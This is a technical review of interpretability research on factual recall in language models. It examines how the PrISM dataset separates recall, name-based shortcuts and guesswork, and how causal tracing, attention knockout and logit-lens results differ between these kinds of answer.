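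These checks remove obvious clues, but they leave answers that a well-informed model could guess. One of the prompt's examples of a suitable fact is that "the horror actor" Vincent Price performed the spoken part of Michael Jackson's "Thriller". A model that had not been trained on this fact could still name Price because he is one of the most famous horror actors. One benchmark question asks which Hindu temple complex in Delhi opened on 6 November 2005. Akshardham is an obvious answer even for a model that has not stored the date.

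The researchers also checked some facts by hand, but this was unlikely to find facts that are too easy to guess. They looked at the 237 facts for which four strong models all failed at least one question, and removed 43. This is a good way to find faulty questions, but models would mostly answer correctly when a fact is easy to guess, so it would never reach the human check.

The results for small models are somewhat reassuring. Gemma 3 1B encoded only 14.3% of the facts, so a model needs more than fluency to guess most answers from the passages. However, a larger model knows more about what is typical of actors or temples and can make better guesses from the same clues. Excluding reasoning does not prevent such guesses, since GPT-2 XL produces no reasoning text and still infers countries from names.

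A more direct check would be to replace only the subject of the passage with an invented one. If the model still gives the recorded answer, the rest of the passage is enough to produce it, so the original result is not evidence of a stored fact.

### Answers that appear only after reasoning

Reasoning helps with these facts, which is surprising because none of them requires several steps of deduction. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, studied this in Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B, in which users can switch reasoning on or off. They drew up to 100 answers per question and measured how often at least one of $k$ answers was correct. Reasoning raised this figure for every model on both sets of questions, and in some cases nearly doubled it.

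This measure cannot separate recall from luck, because it rewards rare successes. If a model gives the right answer with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

An answer with a probability of 2% has an 87% chance of appearing at least once in 100 attempts. Reasoning might raise that chance by making the answers more varied, without improving access to stored facts.

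Calderon and colleagues tested this explanation by counting the questions that models answered correctly nearly every time. Reasoning increased that number in most of the models trained to reason, which more varied guessing would not do. Three Gemma 3 models had no such training and only followed an instruction to reason step by step. With reasoning, they were right at least once on more questions but consistently right on fewer. A test set for these models should not count a fact as stored just because the answer appeared after reasoning.

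Reasoning also helped mainly with encoded facts. In the models trained to reason, it recovered 40–65% of the encoded facts that they did not know directly, but less than 20% of the facts they had not encoded. Calderon and colleagues take this as evidence that reasoning helps to retrieve stored answers. They acknowledge that it does not rule out inference, since a model that lacks a fact may also lack the related facts needed to infer it.

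Gekhman and colleagues found two ways in which reasoning text helps Gemini 2.5 Flash. The first works regardless of what the text says. When they replaced the reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length, accuracy on one set of questions was 26.2%, compared with 20.6% without reasoning. A single "Let me think." helped less, so the extra computation seems to matter. Beyond about 2,000 tokens of filler, the benefit on these questions declined.

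The second way depends on related facts. The model named the wrong person as the tenth king of Nepal when it answered without reasoning, but reached Birendra when it reasoned by listing the kings in order. The researchers extracted such facts from the reasoning, deleted any statement that revealed the answer, and gave the rest to the model with reasoning switched off. This recovered most of the benefit of reasoning, while filler of similar length helped much less.

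On the same set of questions, 41.4% of answers were correct when all the checked facts in the reasoning were true, compared with 26.4% when at least one was false. Hard questions may produce both false facts and wrong answers, but a smaller difference remained when the researchers compared answers to the same question.

Facts that a model recalls only after writing out its reasoning are poorly suited to studying how it retrieves a fact from its weights. By the time the model answers, the text contains many other facts, perhaps including the answer, and attention can copy from them. An experiment on the final word would measure this copying, much as the subject of a query has almost no effect on the prediction "hockey" when the query contains the word "ice". PrISM's queries avoid the problem of written reasoning because the model has to continue them immediately.

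### Facts that depend on the form of the question

A model may recall a fact in every test of one format and still fail to recall it in another. In *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) followed 230 facts through the training of OLMo-3-7B, using the intermediate versions its developers published. They tested each fact in six formats, including sentence completion, open questions, multiple choice and true-or-false statements, with ten wordings per format.

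If all formats drew on the same stored fact, a model that gives the fact in one format should also give it in any other format it can handle. In 47.9% of 1,031 tests, the model failed to do so at the expected point in training. For a version with 32 billion parameters, the figure was 50.3%.

The researchers counted a model as able to handle a format once it reliably gave 25% of the facts in that format. This threshold is low, so some failures may have occurred because the model was still learning the format. But general difficulty with a format cannot explain all of the failures, because in the fully trained 7B model, 23% of the variation in scores came from particular combinations of fact and format, beyond what the difficulty of each would predict.

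Elhelo and colleagues then looked for the parts of the model that support one fact in one format. In an earlier 7B OLMo model, they switched off small sets of attention heads and MLP neurons chosen for recalling a country's official language in a given format. Accuracy on that fact fell by 29% to 89% in the chosen format, but by no more than 8% for the same fact in other formats or for other facts in the same format. The search was designed to find such specific sets, so the model may also use other parts to recall the fact. The results suggest that a mechanism found with unfinished sentences may not explain how the model answers a question about the same fact.

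Multiple-choice results are especially easy to misread. Without answer choices, nearly all of the 13 models tested in WikiProfile did worse on questions that ask for the earlier entity than on questions in the other direction. When the models could choose from four answers, nine did better on the questions that ask for the earlier entity. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models can recognise answers they fail to produce. The models may also be eliminating wrong answers. For example, the question about Bobby Paterson's new band mentions former members of Friends Again, and "Friends Again" is one of the four options, so a model could rule it out from the wording of the question.

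For interpretability, it is safest to test a fact in the format the experiment will use. WikiProfile tests only short answers, so its profiles do not show whether a model would also produce the fact correctly in the middle of a long text.

### Stable answers from shortcuts

All these tests vary the question but keep the subject, so any clue in the subject's name remains. For example, GPT-2 XL answers "Ukraine" for the invented name Serok Nuvrome, which meets PrISM's standard for a confident answer. If the name makes "Ukraine" much more probable than other countries, drawing more samples would not expose the shortcut, and ranking would also favour "Ukraine". A Wikipedia passage could add further clues, such as a birthplace or the names of relatives.

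Rewording helps against prompt bias, because a cue in one template may be absent from the next. But if "London" is a likely continuation of every sentence about where someone was born, the model will give that answer for all the wordings. High agreement is therefore good evidence that the model isn't guessing, but almost no evidence that it isn't using a shortcut. To detect a shortcut, a researcher has to change or remove the subject and see whether the answer stays the same.

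## Building a test set for one model

Page views, cue filters and agreement between wordings each catch a problem the others miss, so a test set needs to combine them. PrISM does this and adds invented subjects, about whom a model cannot have stored anything. Saynova and colleagues provide one set each for GPT-2 XL, Llama 2 7B and Llama 2 13B in the final version of their paper (Findings of ACL 2025).

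Each model needs its own test set because the labels describe how that model probably reached its answers. One model may have stored Thomas Ong's citizenship, while another may infer "Singapore" from his surname. The researcher can reuse the facts, templates, page views and invented names, but has to collect each new model's answers and run the filters again.

This takes little computation. For location of formation, LAMA has 936 subjects, Saynova and colleagues add 1,000 invented ones, and there are 14 templates:

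$$(936 + 1{,}000) \times 14 = 27{,}104$$

The prompt filter puts two generic subjects into each template, which adds another 28 runs. The name filter does not apply to bands and companies. For citizenship, it adds two runs per person, or 4,000 for the 2,000 invented people. Causal tracing takes far more runs. A query of ten tokens has 480 states in GPT-2 XL, one per token and layer, so restoring each state once for 1,000 such queries takes 480,000 runs. The compute needed to build a set is therefore no reason to reuse one made for another model.

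### Three decisions and four kinds of answer

PrISM sorts answers by three questions.

1. Is the model completing a fact? The query must state a subject and a relation, and the answer must be of the right type, such as a place for a birthplace. If not, the case is generic language modelling.
2. Is the answer confident, meaning that it is among the top three for at least five wordings? If not, it is guesswork.
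3. Does the answer rest on a shortcut? If so, it is heuristics recall. If not, it is exact fact recall.

The third question is whether the model has probably memorised the fact, and whether the filters find a cue in the name or wording. PrISM uses an answer only if the fact is probably memorised and the filters find no cue, or if the fact is probably not memorised and the filters do find one.

| Confident answers | A filter finds a cue | No filter finds a cue |
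|---|---|---|
| Model has probably memorised the fact | Left out | Exact fact recall, if correct |
| Model has probably not memorised the fact | Heuristics recall | Left out |

### How each set is filled

For generic language modelling, Saynova and colleagues took sentences from a copy of the English Wikipedia with about 6.5 million articles. Each sentence begins with all or part of the article's title, so that its subject is in the same place as in the fact queries. For example, the article on the artist John Doyle supplied "Doyle continued to exhibit miniatures until 1835, but by", where the next word is "then". The researchers dropped sentences with fewer than five words and those with more than three capitalised words, which are often headings, and cut the rest at ten words. They also dropped sentences whose next word began with a capital letter or a number, since the model might then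 be completing a fact. The final set has 1,000 sentences from 1,000 articles.

The rule about capital letters misses facts whose objects are ordinary words. One sentence says that the sedative dexmedetomidine is notable for its ability to provide sedation "without" something, which is a fact about the drug. GPT-2 XL predicted "and" instead of "without", so it may not have been recalling anything. The set is still a mixture of ordinary prose and factual statements, and its label depends on the form of the next word in Wikipedia.

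For the guesswork examples, the researchers started from LAMA subjects with a page-view score of up to 1,000. They put each subject into every template for the relation and collected the model's top three answers. To exclude continuations such as "the", they accepted an answer only if LAMA records it as the correct object for at least one subject of that relation. They then kept the answers that appeared under exactly one template, whether right or wrong.

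Heuristics recall uses only invented subjects, whose names the researchers took from an online fantasy name generator. For each relation about people, they used 1,000 names in the style of Dungeons & Dragons and 200 each that sound German, Korean, Russian, French and Japanese. They also generated 700 town names in the style of seven regions, and names of bands, companies and publications. They removed duplicates and any name that matched a Wikidata entry, then ran the same templates with the remaining names. They kept confident answers for which the filters found exactly one kind of cue.

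The test for a valid answer is looser here than for guesswork. When the answer should be a place, any capitalized continuation is valid, so GPT-2 XL's "Hell" for Olre Hellspirit counts as a place of origin, though LAMA is unlikely to list it as one. For field of work, the answer has to match an object that Wikidata records for that relation.

For exact fact recall, the researchers went back to LAMA and took the subjects with scores above 1,000. They kept an answer if it was correct, confident and free of any cue the filters could find.

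### Three published examples

Saynova and colleagues publish sample entries for GPT-2 XL, including one from each of the three sets that involve facts.

| | Thomas Ong | Serok Nuvrome | Sonar Kollektiv |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relation | Citizenship | Citizenship | Location of formation |
| Page-view score | 1,418 | 0 (invented) | 215 |
| Model's answer | Singapore | Ukraine | Russia |
| Recorded object | Singapore | None | Berlin |
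| Templates with this answer in the top three | 7 of 7 | 6 of 7 | 1 of 14 |
| Cue | None found | Name | Not tested |
| Label | Exact fact recall | Heuristics recall | Guesswork |

If Ong's page-view score had been 950, PrISM would have left the same answer under the same seven templates out of every set, because it includes subjects with few page views only as guesses, and a guess must appear under a single template.

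Nuvrome's entry is the most secure of the three in one respect, because he is invented and the model cannot have recalled his citizenship. But the paper's reading of the answer "Ukraine" as a name shortcut depends on the name filter, since a fantasy name doesn't suggest a country to compare with the answer. The Korean or Japanese-sounding names allow an additional check. For Hirashima Hideyoshi, also invented, GPT-2 XL answered "Japan", as expected if the model responds to the sound of the name.

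The answer "Russia" for Sonar Kollektiv, a record label from Berlin, may not be a pure guess. "Kollektiv" is the German word for "collective", and also the Russian word written in Latin letters. The model could have made a weak association with Russia that was strong enough to reach the top three under only one wording. PrISM would not have caught this, because it does not run the cue filters on guesses and the name filter covers only people. The guesswork set can therefore contain answers based on weak shortcuts as well as answers with no basis.

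### Many queries from few facts

Each model's generic language modelling set has 1,000 sentences. For the other three sets, the table gives the number of queries and, in brackets, the number of facts they are based on.

| Model | Guesswork | Heuristics recall | Exact fact recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 3,282 (3,181) | 8,352 (1,868) | 1,322 (191) |
| Llama 2 7B | 2,917 (2,846) | 8,414 (1,960) | 5,481 (580) |
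| Llama 2 13B | 2,822 (2,220) | 9,224 (2,062) | 5,995 (601) |

The sizes of these sets don't show how often a model recalls facts rather than using shortcuts. GPT-2 XL's heuristics set is six times as large as its exact recall set partly because the researchers generated thousands of names. With twice as many names, the heuristics set would be about twice as large.

The 1,322 exact recall queries for GPT-2 XL come from only 191 facts, or about seven queries per fact. Seven of the queries are about Thomas Ong, and if GPT-2 XL answers them based on his surname, all seven labels are wrong. The model also probably processes "Thomas Ong is a citizen of" and "Thomas Ong, who is a citizen of" in similar ways, so the second query adds less information than a query about somebody else would.

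A standard formula from survey statistics estimates how many independent observations such a set is worth:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m - 1)\rho}$$

Here $n$ is the number of queries, $m$ is the average number of queries per fact, and $\rho$ is the correlation between measurements on the same fact. The 1,322 queries are equivalent to 1,322 independent observations if $\rho$ is 0, and to 191 if $\rho$ is 1. At an assumed value of 0.5, they are equivalent to about 334, and a confidence interval should be about twice as wide as one that treats the queries as independent. A researcher can avoid guessing $\rho$ by averaging over the wordings of each fact before comparing facts, or by resampling whole facts when computing the interval.

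Averaging within facts also gives each fact equal weight. Otherwise, a fact about a country of origin can count up to 16 times, and one about a birthplace at most five. This matters when comparing models, because their sets contain different mixes of relations. The Llama 2 13B set has an average of ten exact recall queries per fact. Birthplaces, places of death, citizenships and capitals have at most eight templates each, so a good part of that set must come from the other three relations. A difference in results between GPT-2 XL and Llama 2 could therefore come from different proportions of relations, such as citizenships and record labels, rather than from the models themselves.

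The heuristics sets are smaller than the paper's pseudocode implies. In the pseudocode, a wording counts towards the required five only if the filters find a single kind of cue. Every fact should then contribute at least five queries, so the 1,868 facts for GPT-2 XL should give at least 9,340, but the set has 8,352. The averages for the two Llama models are also below five. The researchers most likely checked for five agreeing wordings first, and then removed those with no cue or more than one kind. If they built the exact recall sets in this order too, a flagged wording would remove one of a birthplace's queries rather than the whole birthplace. Anyone who rebuilds PrISM has to choose one of these orders and should report which.

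### Invented subjects as a control

Besides supplying examples of shortcuts, invented subjects can show how often an answer would pass the tests for exact recall when there is nothing to recall. GPT-2 XL gave 1,771 confident, unflagged answers about such subjects. PrISM leaves these out, but all of them would have counted as exact fact recall if the subjects had been real and well known and the answers correct.

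Saynova and colleagues conclude that the filters need to be combined with an estimate of memorisation, so the exact recall set also requires high page views. But high page views do not remove the shortcut. GPT-2 XL's exact recall set includes "Palermo is the capital of", with the answer "Sicily" and a page-view score of 34,273. A model that can guess an invented town's country or region from the form of its name can do the same for a famous real town.

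The risk is greatest for capitals, which account for 938 of the 1,771 answers. These seem to be counts of queries, since one invented band accounts for six of them. The relation has six templates, so 938 queries must cover at least 157 different town-answer pairs, from only 700 invented towns. The whole exact recall set for GPT-2 XL has 191 facts.

A researcher could turn this into a correction for each relation. Suppose, for illustration, that 20% of invented towns receive a confident answer with no detected cue, and that such answers would be right for half of real towns. About ten of 100 well-known capitals would pass every test even if the model had stored nothing about them. If 60 pass, the shortcut could account for up to a sixth of them. If only 15 pass, the relation is of little use for studying recall. This method assumes that real names hint at the answer as much as invented ones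 do. A researcher could make that assumption more plausible by generating names with the same endings as the real towns.

The control works only if the model has learned nothing about the subjects. Saynova and colleagues could search Wikidata only for exact matches, so the name of a character in an online story would pass. Part of a name can also be associated with facts, as when GPT-2 XL gave philosophy as the field of Nina Schopenhauer. The published examples are also now on the web. A model trained on the paper may have learned to continue "Serok Nuvrome, a citizen of" with "Ukraine", so newer models need newly generated names.

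### What else differs between the sets

The sets are meant to differ in how the model reached its answer, but the selection makes them differ in other ways too.

| | Guesswork | Heuristics recall | Exact fact recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Real, little viewed | Invented | Real, much viewed |
| Answer | Right or wrong | Has no correct answer | Right |
| Templates that agree | One | Five or more | Five or more |
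| Cues | Not tested | One kind | None found |

Among PrISM's real subjects, page views alone distinguish guesswork from exact recall, because the dataset contains no confident answers about little-viewed subjects and no guesses about much-viewed ones. If an experiment finds that the model processes guesswork and exact recall differently, the cause could be confidence, or the model having more associations with familiar names, whatever the query asks.

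The comparison between shortcuts and exact recall has a similar problem. The tokenizer probably splits "Nuvrome" into several fragments, the last of which means little by itself, while a familiar surname may be a single token. Causal tracing focuses on the last token of the subject, so a difference there could come from how the names are tokenized.

The real and invented subjects also differ in kind. For country of origin, 400 of the 909 LAMA subjects are films or television programmes, and 145 fall under music. The researchers generated 500 band names for this relation, along with names of books, newspapers, magazines, anime and manga, but no names of films or television programmes. An average over the invented subjects therefore mostly reflects results for bands, while an average over the real ones gives much more weight to film and television.

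The most important gap in the heuristics set is that it has no correct shortcut answers about real people, although these are the ones that end up in known subsets. Such answers probably exist, since 172 of GPT-2 XL's known CounterFact queries are about little-viewed subjects and have a flag for the name or wording.

Saynova and colleagues chose strict thresholds because they wanted good examples of each kind of answer, not a label for every query. This is a fair reason for PrISM to leave out many answers. A researcher testing whether causal tracing gives the same results for all correct answers needs a few clean cases of each kind, and the omitted answers are mostly ambiguous.

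The defence is weaker when the question is why the pictures differ. Choosing famous subjects for recall and invented ones for shortcuts makes each label more reliable but widens the gap in familiarity between the sets. Stricter thresholds would widen it further. To attribute a difference to recall, a researcher needs sets that are alike in everything else, even if some of the labels are less certain.

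### A matched alternative

A matched set could use only real people and a single relation, such as citizenship. The researcher would sort the people by how much training text connects them with their country and by which country their names suggest to the model.

| | Name suggests the right country | Name suggests another country |
|---|---|---|
| Much text connects person and country | Right answer, from memory or the name | Right answer, probably from memory |
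| Almost no text connects them | Right answer, probably from the name | Wrong answer, probably from the name |

The useful comparison is between the two cells whose right answers have one probable source each. Both contain correct answers about real people, so a difference between them can't come from whether the answer is correct or whether the person exists. The researcher could then pair queries that have the same template, the same answer and the same number of tokens in the name, with a similar probability for that answer.

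For example, if the surname "Ong" alone makes the model favour Singapore, Thomas Ong belongs in the left column because the model's answer for him is ambiguous. Augustine Ong, a Malaysian scientist, would then belong in the right column. If the model answers "Malaysia" for him under all seven templates, the surname cannot be the reason, although "Augustine" would need its own test.

The groups would still differ in familiarity, because models mostly store facts about people who appear often in their training text. A third group could help to separate familiarity from recall. It would use questions about well-known people that ask for something texts rarely mention, such as where a famous actor was born, when the model gives a common answer like London based on the question's wording. These people are as familiar as those in the memory group, so if the model's internal states look the same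 for both groups, the pattern probably reflects the familiar name. This comparison would remove the difference in familiarity but bring back one in correctness, because most of the third group's answers would be wrong.

The matched set is also biased. When a name suggests another country, the model has to recall the person's citizenship despite a competing answer, which may involve different computation from recalling it when the name suggests no country. Adding people with neutral names would show whether this matters, but it would rely more on the name filter, because the model could still guess the answer from a name that only seems neutral.

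For GPT-2 XL, the set might be too small to use. PrISM found only 191 exact recall facts across seven relations. A matched set would need people from a single relation whose names suggest the wrong answer, each with a suitable partner. The Llama 2 models are better candidates, with about 600 facts each, and a researcher could look beyond LAMA for more people. Even 50 well-matched pairs would support a comparison that PrISM's thousands of queries cannot, as long as the researcher treats the sample size as 50 pairs, not 700 queries.

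## Interpretability results for each kind of answer

Researchers can use PrISM's four sets to test whether an interpretability method gives the same result for every kind of answer, although the sets differ in more than how the model reached its answers. Saynova and colleagues ran causal tracing, attention knockout and the logit lens on them, and each method's results differed between sets. Only exact fact recall produced a clear peak in the middle MLP layers at the last subject token, where Meng and colleagues had located fact recall.

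### A common scale for large and small effects

The indirect effect in causal tracing is a difference between two probabilities, so queries whose answers the model considers more probable tend to count more in an average. Suppose noise lowers the probability of "Sweden" from 0.60 to 0.10, and restoring a state raises it to 0.40. In another query, noise lowers the probability of "Norway" from 0.06 to 0.01, and restoring the same state raises it to 0.04. Restoring the state recovers three fifths of the lost probability in both queries, but the indirect effects are 0.30 and 0.03, so the first query counts ten times as much in the average.

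Saynova and colleagues therefore divide by the total effect of the noise, adapting a measure from *Does Localization Inform Editing?*:

$$\text{NIE}(o) = \frac{P_{\text{patched}}(o) - P_{\text{noised}}(o)}{\left|P_{\text{clean}}(o) - P_{\text{noised}}(o)\right|}$$

Both queries now have a normalised indirect effect of 0.6. Dividing by a tiny total effect can produce values far above 1 or below −1, so the researchers limit the result to between −1 and 1.

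The cap does not remove the problem. If noise lowers a probability from 0.200 to 0.199 and restoring a state raises it to 0.203, the formula gives 4, which the cap reduces to 1, so a query in which the subject hardly matters counts as a complete recovery. The absolute value in the denominator causes another problem. If noise raises the probability from 0.20 to 0.30 and restoring a state returns it to 0.20, the state has fully undone the effect of the noise but scores −1. The original measure, which has no absolute value, would give 1. Both cases should be most common among answers that follow from the wording of the query, so the averages for shortcuts are harder to interpret than those for recall.

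### Causal tracing on each set

The researchers traced 1,000 queries from each set with the same settings as Meng and colleagues. This table summarises their results for MLP layers in GPT-2 XL.

| Set | Last subject token, middle layers | Final position, late layers |
|---|---|---|
| Exact fact recall | Clear peak, higher than anywhere else | Small effect |
| Heuristics recall | One of several peaks of similar height | Another of these peaks |
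| Guesswork | Some increase | Strongest effect |
| Generic language modelling | No special role | Strongest effect |

For heuristics recall, the subject's tokens also matter in early layers, so no single region stands out. Saynova and colleagues suggest that the model uses some memorised information here, since the last subject token matters more than it does in generic text. The results for the two Llama 2 models broadly agree with those for GPT-2 XL, except that the contrast between recall and guesswork is less sharp. According to a footnote in an earlier version of the paper, guesswork in the Llama models has a slightly larger effect at the last subject token than at the final position.

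The researchers say the missing peak in generic text further supports the idea that middle MLP layers store facts, because these sentences require no stored fact. This control is weak because the next word in a sentence like "Doyle continued to exhibit miniatures until 1835, but by" hardly depends on who Doyle was. Any component that processes the subject would therefore seem unimportant, whether or not it stores facts. A better control would use sentences in which the subject strongly affects the next word but predicting that word requires no fact about the subject, such as sentences that repeat the name.

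### The mixture test

In another experiment, the researchers pooled 330 queries from exact fact recall, 340 from heuristics recall and 330 from guesswork. The average over the 1,000 queries had the familiar peak in the middle layers at the last subject token, although 67% of them came from sets that do not clearly show that peak on their own.

Invented numbers show how this can happen.

| Set | Share of queries | Effect at last subject token | Effect at final position |
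|---|---|---|---|
| Exact fact recall | 33% | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| Heuristics recall | 34% | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Guesswork | 33% | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| All queries | 100% | 0.25 | 0.17 |

The recall queries have a strong effect in one place, while the others have weaker effects in several places, so recall determines where the average peaks. If the other two sets stay equal in size, the final position would have the larger average only if exact recall made up less than about one in eight queries. The location of a pooled peak is therefore very weak evidence of how many queries involve recall.

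The test shows that a minority of queries can produce the peak. Saynova and colleagues acknowledge that it does not prove this happened in earlier studies, because a set made up entirely of recalled facts would have a peak in the same place. The evidence that earlier sets were mixed comes from the audit of CounterFact, which found cues the model could have used but did not show that the model used them.

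The 67% is the share of queries with other labels, not the share that lack the effect. Guesswork queries also show some increase at the last subject token, so part of the pooled peak probably comes from queries outside the recall set.

Separating the answers mostly supports the hypothesis of Meng and colleagues that middle MLP layers retrieve facts. On exact fact recall alone, the peak at the last subject token is higher than in the pooled average, and the effect at the final position is smaller. If the hypothesis is correct, removing answers that do not need retrieval should produce both changes.

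Pooling has a larger effect without normalisation, because recall answers tend to be more probable and dominate the average. When Saynova and colleagues normalised the effects, the pooled peak at the last subject token became weaker. They suggest comparing the normalised and unnormalised plots as a check on any test set, since the two should look similar if the queries are similar. This takes almost no extra work. A difference may mean that the set mixes recall with shortcuts, but it could also arise among recalled facts alone if the model processes probable and improbable answers differently.

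### Probable and improbable answers

An answer's probability seems to affect the tracing results. The main results use answers near the top of each set's ranking by probability. When Saynova and colleagues repeated the experiment with answers from the bottom of the ranking, the final position mattered more and the unnormalised effects were far smaller. For the pooled queries in GPT-2 XL, the plot's vertical axis runs to about 0.15 for probable answers and about 0.006 for improbable ones.

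PrISM's test for confidence does not prevent this, because it uses an answer's rank, not its probability. Saynova and colleagues offer two explanations. Their test may not measure confidence well enough, or models may work differently when the answer has a low probability. If the second explanation is right, some of the contrast between recall and guesswork could reflect probability instead of the source of the answer.

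The selection of queries makes this harder to judge. If the researchers took the 1,000 queries with the most probable answers from each GPT-2 XL set, they used the top 76% of the exact recall set, 30% of the guesswork set and 12% of the heuristics recall set. A cleaner comparison would match queries across the sets by the probability of the answer.

### Cutting attention to the subject

Causal tracing results could also differ because the method works better on some kinds of query than others. An early version of the paper acknowledged this problem. The final version adds attention knockout, which, unlike causal tracing, uses no noise, so the two methods are unlikely to fail in the same way.

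The table shows roughly how much the answer's probability falls in GPT-2 XL when the final position cannot attend to the subject or to the other words of the query. It also gives the earlier results from Geva and colleagues for correct CounterFact answers.

| Queries | Subject blocked | Other words blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Exact fact recall | 80% | 15–45% |
| Guesswork | 40% | 50% |
| Heuristics recall | No clear fall | 20% |
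| Generic language modelling | 7% | 50% |
| Correct CounterFact answers | Up to 60% | 35–45% |

The results still support the conclusion that the final position reads critical information from the subject in the middle and upper layers, and the effect is stronger for exact fact recall than in the original study. Saynova and colleagues report that early information from the other words, which express the relation, matters less for exact recall than for guesswork or generic text. This weakens the original conclusion about these words but does not refute it, because the new range of 15% to 45% overlaps with the earlier 35% to 45%.

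They suggest that the CounterFact results average over exact recall and guesswork. This is consistent with the numbers, because an equal mix of 80% and 40% falls gives 60%. But a set with three quarters exact recall and one quarter shortcuts would also give 60% if blocking the subject has no effect on the shortcuts. The knockout result is consistent with either mixture, and with a set of similar queries that each show a fall of about 60%.

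The weaker dependence on the relation raises the question of whether the exact recall set contains mere associations. A model that had only learned to associate a person with Singapore would depend on the name but little on the relation, since the final word "of" may be enough to suggest a country. Retrieving a specific fact should require the relation, at least when the subject has several possible answers of the same type. The result does not show that the set contains mere associations, because the final position may already have received information about the relation in earlier layers. Repeating the knockout on people whose country of birth differs from their country of citizenship would be a useful test, because the model has to use the relation to answer both questions correctly.

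### Where the answer first appears

A third comparison uses the logit lens to find extraction events, in which the top word in one layer's output at the final position matches the model's answer. Geva and colleagues found that in these events the answer had an average rank of about 1,000 in the subject's state and attention raised it to the top, so attention does more than pass on the subject's top-ranked word. Blocking the subject cut the share of queries with an extraction event in attention by more than half, to 30.2%.

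For exact fact recall, Saynova and colleagues found higher extraction rates than in the earlier study. For generic text, late MLP layers produced most of the extraction events. For heuristics recall, the rates were so high that the researchers extended the vertical axis from 0.35 to 0.9. The answers seemed to come from MLP layers at the final position. Together with the knockout results, this suggests that the model often produces a shortcut answer there without retrieving much from the subject.

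However, a high extraction rate in MLP layers is not enough to identify a shortcut. *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?* (2024) used the same measure and found that MLP layers extract the answer in most languages, often when attention has not already extracted it, while in English attention does most of the extraction. A researcher who treated MLP extraction as a sign of shortcuts could therefore mislabel recalled facts in languages other than English.

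Guesswork had much lower extraction rates. Its answers appeared among the top ten words of each output but not among the top three. The researchers conclude that the model raises the answer's probability gradually in late MLP layers. The labels may explain part of this result. PrISM's guesses include the model's second and third choices, and an answer that does not rank first at the end is less likely to rank first in an earlier layer.

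### Name-based answers that barely need the name

The knockout result for heuristics recall combines two kinds of shortcut. When the wording suggests the answer, blocking the subject clearly raises the answer's probability. This makes sense because an unfamiliar name can only make an answer the wording already favours less likely. But when the name is supposed to suggest the answer, blocking it lowers the probability only slightly. A larger drop would be expected if GPT-2 XL answers "Ukraine" because "Serok Nuvrome" resembles a Ukrainian name, since the final position should then need information from the name.

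The information could reach the final position indirectly. In "Serok Nuvrome, a citizen of", it can pass from the name to the word "citizen" in an early layer, and then from "citizen" to the final position. Blocking the direct connection leaves this route open. The same route exists for recalled facts, yet blocking the direct connection from the subject lowers their probability by 80%. The difference may arise because the form of a name is available in the first layers and can spread to other words early, while the model retrieves a stored fact only after several layers. A researcher could test this by blocking the connections from the name to every later word.

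Another possibility is that some of the labels are wrong. A country that often follows the name filter's sentence about common names could be among the top ten continuations for almost any name. The filter has no neutral name for comparison, so it cannot distinguish a country that the name suggests from one that the sentence suggests.

Causal tracing provides some evidence that the names matter, because the last subject token is more important for name bias than for prompt bias, relative to the final position. But the normalised effect measures only a state's contribution to recovering the lost probability, not the size of the loss. Saynova and colleagues say the weak knockout effects need further analysis. Until somebody explains them, the results for heuristics recall are better evidence that these answers differ from recalled facts than that names produce them.

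### Predicting the label from the trace

To measure how different the four kinds of answer are, Saynova and colleagues trained a neural network with one layer of 50 neurons to predict a query's label from its causal tracing results. The network's input is the indirect effect in every layer of the language model at three positions: the first subject token, the last subject token and the final position. For GPT-2 XL, this makes 144 numbers per query. The researchers trained the network on 750 queries of each kind and tested it on 1,000 others.

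The network labelled 73% of the test queries correctly for GPT-2 XL, 78% for Llama 2 7B and 74% for Llama 2 13B, compared with 25% by chance. It recognised generic text most reliably. The next table gives the number of errors for each pair of labels in both directions, calculated from the paper's results.

| Labels confused | GPT-2 XL | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact recall and heuristics recall | 80 | 40 | 27 |
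| Exact recall and guesswork | 30 | 37 | 80 |
| Heuristics recall and guesswork | 80 | 59 | 61 |
| Exact recall and generic text | 5 | 4 | 10 |
| Heuristics recall and generic text | 20 | 40 | 52 |
| Guesswork and generic text | 56 | 42 | 30 |
| All errors | 271 | 222 | 260 |

The classifier rarely confuses exact recall with generic text, but its other errors vary by model. In GPT-2 XL, it mistakes 52 of 250 recall queries for shortcuts and 15 for guesses. In Llama 2 13B, it mistakes 12 for shortcuts and 31 for guesses, and it labels 49 guesses as recall. So although the accuracies are similar, a rule for separating recall from shortcuts in one model may work poorly in another.

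The classifier is also not accurate enough to select recalled facts by itself. Of the GPT-2 XL queries that it labels as exact recall, 80% have that label in PrISM, and the figures for the Llama models are 82% and 75%. These percentages come from a test set with equal numbers of each kind, so they would be lower in a set with a smaller share of recalled facts.

The reported accuracy may overstate how well the classifier would do on new facts. GPT-2 XL's exact recall set contains only 191 facts, which supply the 1,000 queries for training and testing. The researchers do not report keeping all wordings of a fact in the same split, and unless they did, the classifier trained on other wordings of almost every fact in the test. Splitting the data by fact would solve this, but the sets would still differ in other ways, so the classifier could be recognising famous or invented subjects instead of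 how the model reached its answer.

### Locating a fact and editing it

Meng and colleagues supported their account by editing the model where the tracing effects are largest, but *Does Localization Inform Editing?* found that tracing results are almost no help in predicting where an edit will succeed. The paper used 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J completes correctly. The usual methods edit layers 4 to 9, but for many of these facts the tracing effect was strongest elsewhere, such as in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20.

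The edits still worked. The researchers measured how much an edit raised the probability of a chosen false answer, as a share of the largest possible increase. ROME, the editing method of Meng and colleagues, averaged 99% in layer 6 and more than 96% in every other layer tested except the last. Facts with larger tracing effects were slightly harder to edit in layer 6, with a correlation of −0.13, and in most layers the correlation was close to zero.

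The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in ROME's success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%. This comparison alone is not very convincing, because ROME succeeds almost everywhere and leaves little variation to explain. But the researchers also tested other editing methods and other tasks, such as erasing a fact or making the model more certain of it. Across all of these, the layer explained only 58.5% of the variation on average, yet the tracing results never added more than 3.2 percentage points. They helped most when finetuning was used to make the model give the correct answer despite a noised subject, a task that closely resembles causal tracing.

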